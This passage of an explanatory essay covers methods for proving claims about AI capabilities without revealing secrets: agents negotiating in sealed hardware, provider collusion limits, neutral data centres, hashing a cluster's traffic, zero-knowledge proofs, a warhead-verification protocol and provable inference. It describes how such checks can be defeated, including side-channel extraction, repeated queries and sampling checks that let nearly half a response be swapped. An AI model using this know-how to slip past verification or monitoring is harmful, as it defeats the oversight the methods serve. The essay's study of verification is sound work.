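Repeated reviews also increase leakage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, notes that METR had already seen some of the company's non-public evidence in other collaborations. A returning reviewer can ask better questions, but it also becomes a more valuable target for spies. Together, its published estimates reveal a trend. Even a redaction notice leaks something: competitors could learn from the one in this review that Anthropic had information about speeding up research and thought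 it would help them.

### AI agents in sealed hardware

Stephenson and colleagues propose using AI agents as reviewers that cannot take away any of the material they review. The agents run in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

The seller gives the secret to her agent, and the buyer gives his agent a budget. Inside the sealed hardware, her agent shows the secret to his, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything.

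Suppose the secret is worth 100 to the buyer, and the seller could earn 40 from it on her own. The agents split the extra 60 equally, so the price is 40 plus 30, or 70. Without the hardware, she would reveal nothing and earn 40. The agents can make mistakes, but the buyer's budget limits how much his agent can overpay, and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. The hardware takes the place of the trusted third party that let the consultant collect the full value of her proof.

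Rivals could use the hardware to release only a verdict. The rival's agent might examine a developer's model and training records and report whether the claim was true. The developer would keep its method secret, and the rival would not have to rely on a reviewer someone else chose.

The companies that provide the hardware could break into it, however. The scheme therefore divides the secret among several providers, so that nobody can read it unless a set number, *k*, collude. If they escape detection, they share the secret's value equally. If somebody detects them, each pays a penalty. When each break-in has an independent chance *p* of detection, collusion does not pay as long as:

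value of the secret ≤ penalty × *k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With three providers and a detection probability of 0.5, the colluders have a 12.5 per cent chance of escaping. The limit is 3 × 0.875 / 0.125, or 21 times the penalty. At that value, each colluder has a 12.5 per cent chance of gaining seven times the penalty and an 87.5 per cent chance of paying it, so it breaks even. (This calculation follows the paper's appendix. The main text gives the same final formula but starts from an inequality that does not lead to it.)

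The limit depends heavily on detection. The paper roughly estimates that a single break-in has a 0.5 per cent chance of being detected. Three providers colluding are easier to notice than three acting separately, which raises the chance to 4.4 per cent. The limit is then 0.138 times the penalty. The paper puts the penalty at about $7.5 billion, mostly in lost business. The hardware could therefore protect a secret worth about $1 billion, but the methods behind a leading AI model could easily be worth more.

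That estimate assumes a single break-in. A provider that found a lasting way in could copy every secret that passed through the hardware until somebody noticed. Twenty secrets worth $100 million each would be safe individually, but together they would be worth twice the limit.

Even if the hardware never fails, the information revealed by each verdict adds up. A rival that could send in a new agent every week could ask a different yes-or-no question each time. Ten well-chosen questions could pick out one training method from 1,024 possibilities. The two sides would need to agree on the questions and their number before the first session.

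### Who would punish a state

A hardware company that breaks its promise may lose customers and face lawsuits. An intelligence agency has no customers, and its government could order a company on its territory to open the hardware, then compensate it for its losses. The penalty would be close to zero, so the scheme could protect only secrets worth almost nothing.

The two sides could choose providers in different countries, so that neither government controlled enough of them to recover the secret. But a government might break the hardware without the providers' help. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing sealed hardware probably good enough for commercial AI models, but warns that it was not designed to resist great powers.

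Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The discloser would run its computations at home on equipment that produced commitment hashes. It would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where code that both sides had inspected would check the data against the hashes and report only the result. The rival could keep its tests secret too, which would stop the discloser from training a model to pass them. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated part of this with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected shared code and ran it on data they kept private from each other.

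The neutral centre would still need processors that both sides trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. It proposes collecting evidence without a mutually trusted processor. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash everything that went in or out, and an optical splitter would let the host confirm that the inspector received only hashes.

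The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the host to send the matching data to a separate, privacy-preserving facility. If the host had falsified one record in 1,000, then 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. More checks make the evidence stronger without showing the inspector the data, as long as the facility keeps it private. But the method is designed to expose undeclared work in a data centre, so it is better for proving that a state is keeping an agreement than for proving what its AI can do.

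### Inspectors that forget

Schlegel and Sun approach the same problem by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that the person took it. In one of their examples, two countries on the brink of war send generals to inspect each other's bases. The generals see every weapon, negotiate a settlement based on who would win, and then forget what they saw. Each country can show its secret weapons because the other cannot use the knowledge to plan an attack.

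Unlike a human inspector, an AI agent in sealed hardware might inspect the evidence, report a verdict and then be erased. The hardware would have to guarantee that no copy survived, but researchers have already extracted information from such hardware by studying its timing and patterns of memory use.

The generals have to remember something, or they would learn nothing from the inspection. Schlegel and Sun assume that the pill works only once. If inspections continue, a government that forgets every detail will still have a list of verdicts. For example, if an inspector reports each month whether a developer's best model is better than the rival's, the rival can learn from the month the answer changes when it caught up, and so how long the developer's lead lasted.

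Forgetting can also destroy useful reputations. In another of their examples, a gang kills business owners who offer too little money, so that others will pay more. If all the owners forget the killings, the gang gains nothing from them. A reputation for honesty also depends on memory, so an inspector should forget the contents of a disclosure but keep a record of whether the claim was true.

### Proving a claim without showing why it is true

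A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them.

If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Each correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and twenty correct answers multiply the odds that her claim is true by about a million. He never finds out which ball is red, and he learns nothing from any single answer beyond support for her claim, because he already knew whether he had swapped the balls.

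The checker could have written a record of the whole session without the prover, by noting what he had done each time. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the checker can produce a realistic record of the conversation without the prover's help.

The test in which a rival creates a key for the discloser to recover works similarly, since the rival learns nothing new about the key from the answer. But the rival could cheat by submitting somebody else's key, which the discloser would then break for the rival. The discloser should therefore first ask the rival to prove, also in zero knowledge, that it knows the key.

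### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to a physical object. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors want to be sure that the state presents real warheads, but the state does not want to reveal their design. Coe and Vaynman's inspectors face the same conflict.

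The protocol compares each object with a reference warhead. The numbers here are only illustrative:

1. The inspectors choose the reference warhead at random from the state's deployed missiles, where it is unlikely to keep fakes.
2. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with the negative of a real warhead's image. If neutrons passing through one part of the warhead would add 300 counts to a detector, the host preloads that detector with 700.
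3. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are testing.
4. The two sides send the same agreed number of neutrons through each object.
5. They read the detectors together. If the object matches the reference warhead, every detector shows about 1,000 and the image is blank.

A fake that let through 400 neutrons instead of 300 would produce a reading of 1,100. The host could hide this by preloading 600 in one set of detectors, but it would not know which object the inspectors would put that set behind. If they chose the reference warhead, its reading would be 900. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in one round and a 97 per cent chance over five.

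Random variation in the counts could also reveal the design, because it is larger where more neutrons get through. The host compensates by adding variation to the preloads, so that the total varies by the same amount everywhere. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a liquid and contain no electronics, because electronics could hide a recording device.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested a working version of the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No treaty has used it yet. The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors still need a reason to believe that the reference object is a real warhead.

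### When the guarantee survives repetition

Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved in 1994 that a protocol that meets the standard modern definition of zero knowledge still meets it when the prover repeats it, one session after another. So a thousand proofs of the same statement reveal no more than one does, but with differential privacy, the limit on privacy loss rises with every release.

The guarantee may fail if the prover runs several sessions at once. Suppose that in each session the prover either solves one puzzle for the checker or sets the checker a puzzle that only the prover can solve, and reveals its secret to anyone who solves it. This is safe in a single session, but a checker with two sessions open can take the puzzle from one, have the prover solve it in the other, and use the answer to get the secret. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed that some zero-knowledge protocols fail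 in roughly this way. Cryptographers have designed others that remain secure when sessions run at the same time.

The prover also needs a new random number each time. Suppose the secret is 7, and the prover hides it by adding a random number, 20, and sending the checker 27. If the checker later asks for the random number plus twice the secret, and the prover reuses 20, the checker receives 34 and can subtract 27 to find the secret. Sony made this kind of mistake with its digital signatures, which let hackers in 2010 recover the key Sony used to approve software for its PlayStation 3.

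The warhead test has a similar weakness. A detector that starts with 700 counts shows 1,000 after a normal test. If inspectors could repeat the test with twice as many neutrons, the same starting count would rise to 1,300, and they could work out that a normal dose adds 300. The host must therefore control the dose and prepare the detectors afresh for every test.

A perfect protocol reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but a rival can combine the statements from several proofs. If a developer proves that a training run used more than 10²⁵ operations, and later proves that it used fewer than 2 × 10²⁵, the rival knows the size of the run to within a factor of two.

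### Proofs about AI models

In November 2026 Anthropic published a system called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a company first commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

The same technique could settle how much of the work on a theorem the machine did, which a published proof leaves open. The developer could commit to a model, let the rival choose a problem, and then prove that the model produced the answer without help from a mathematician or another model. The model's weights would stay hidden.

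The computational overhead is still high, at 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Song reduces the work by checking only a random sample of the calculation, but at the default setting a company could replace just under half of the words in a response and still pass. That is far too many if the rival wants to know whether a person helped. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work by a factor of about 6.6.

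Calculation alone cannot settle some claims. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a new drug. A possible partner wants proof that the drug works, but it would need a sample to run its own laboratory test, and the sample would reveal the drug's structure.

They prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for every claim of this kind. Their argument uses an enormous table of random results, with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. The company claims to know a molecule that passes every test. A cheat could pick any row, pretend that all its results were passes, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send if that were true. The partner could expose the cheat only by looking up results in that row, but it doesn't know which row to check because the molecule's identity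 is the secret.

The problem disappears if the laboratory digitally signs its results, because the company can then prove that it holds signed passing results for a molecule without revealing which one. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and the partner has to trust it to sign only genuine results, so the two sides need a third party again. They don't need one when a computer can check the whole claim, as it can for a proof in Lean or a recovered key. A claim that experts judged a model's secret plans to be workable would need the experts' signatures.

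### The proven statement is still news

A rival also has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a secret product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. The buyer expects a forklift, but the product is an elephant. Similarly, a government given proof that a model had solved certain problems might wonder whether the model was general or a narrow tool. The government could ask for more proofs, but each one would reveal more about the model.

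None of these methods prevents existence leakage, because the rival has to learn the statement to believe it. Stephenson and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project. If the United States had merely announced that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction, competing programmes could have abandoned dead ends and moved faster. A perfect proof would have made this worse by removing any doubt about the announcement.

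A proof can leak more than an assertion because the claim being proved must be stated exactly. Anthropic and OpenAI could leave the affected algorithms unnamed in their announcement of 5 December, but to prove that they could break a cipher, they would have had to specify it. They could have revealed less by proving that they could break at least one of ten ciphers. A doubting government would create a key for each cipher, and the companies would prove that they had recovered one of the keys without showing which. The government's codebreakers would then have to search ten ciphers for a weakness instead of one, but they would know that at least one could be broken.
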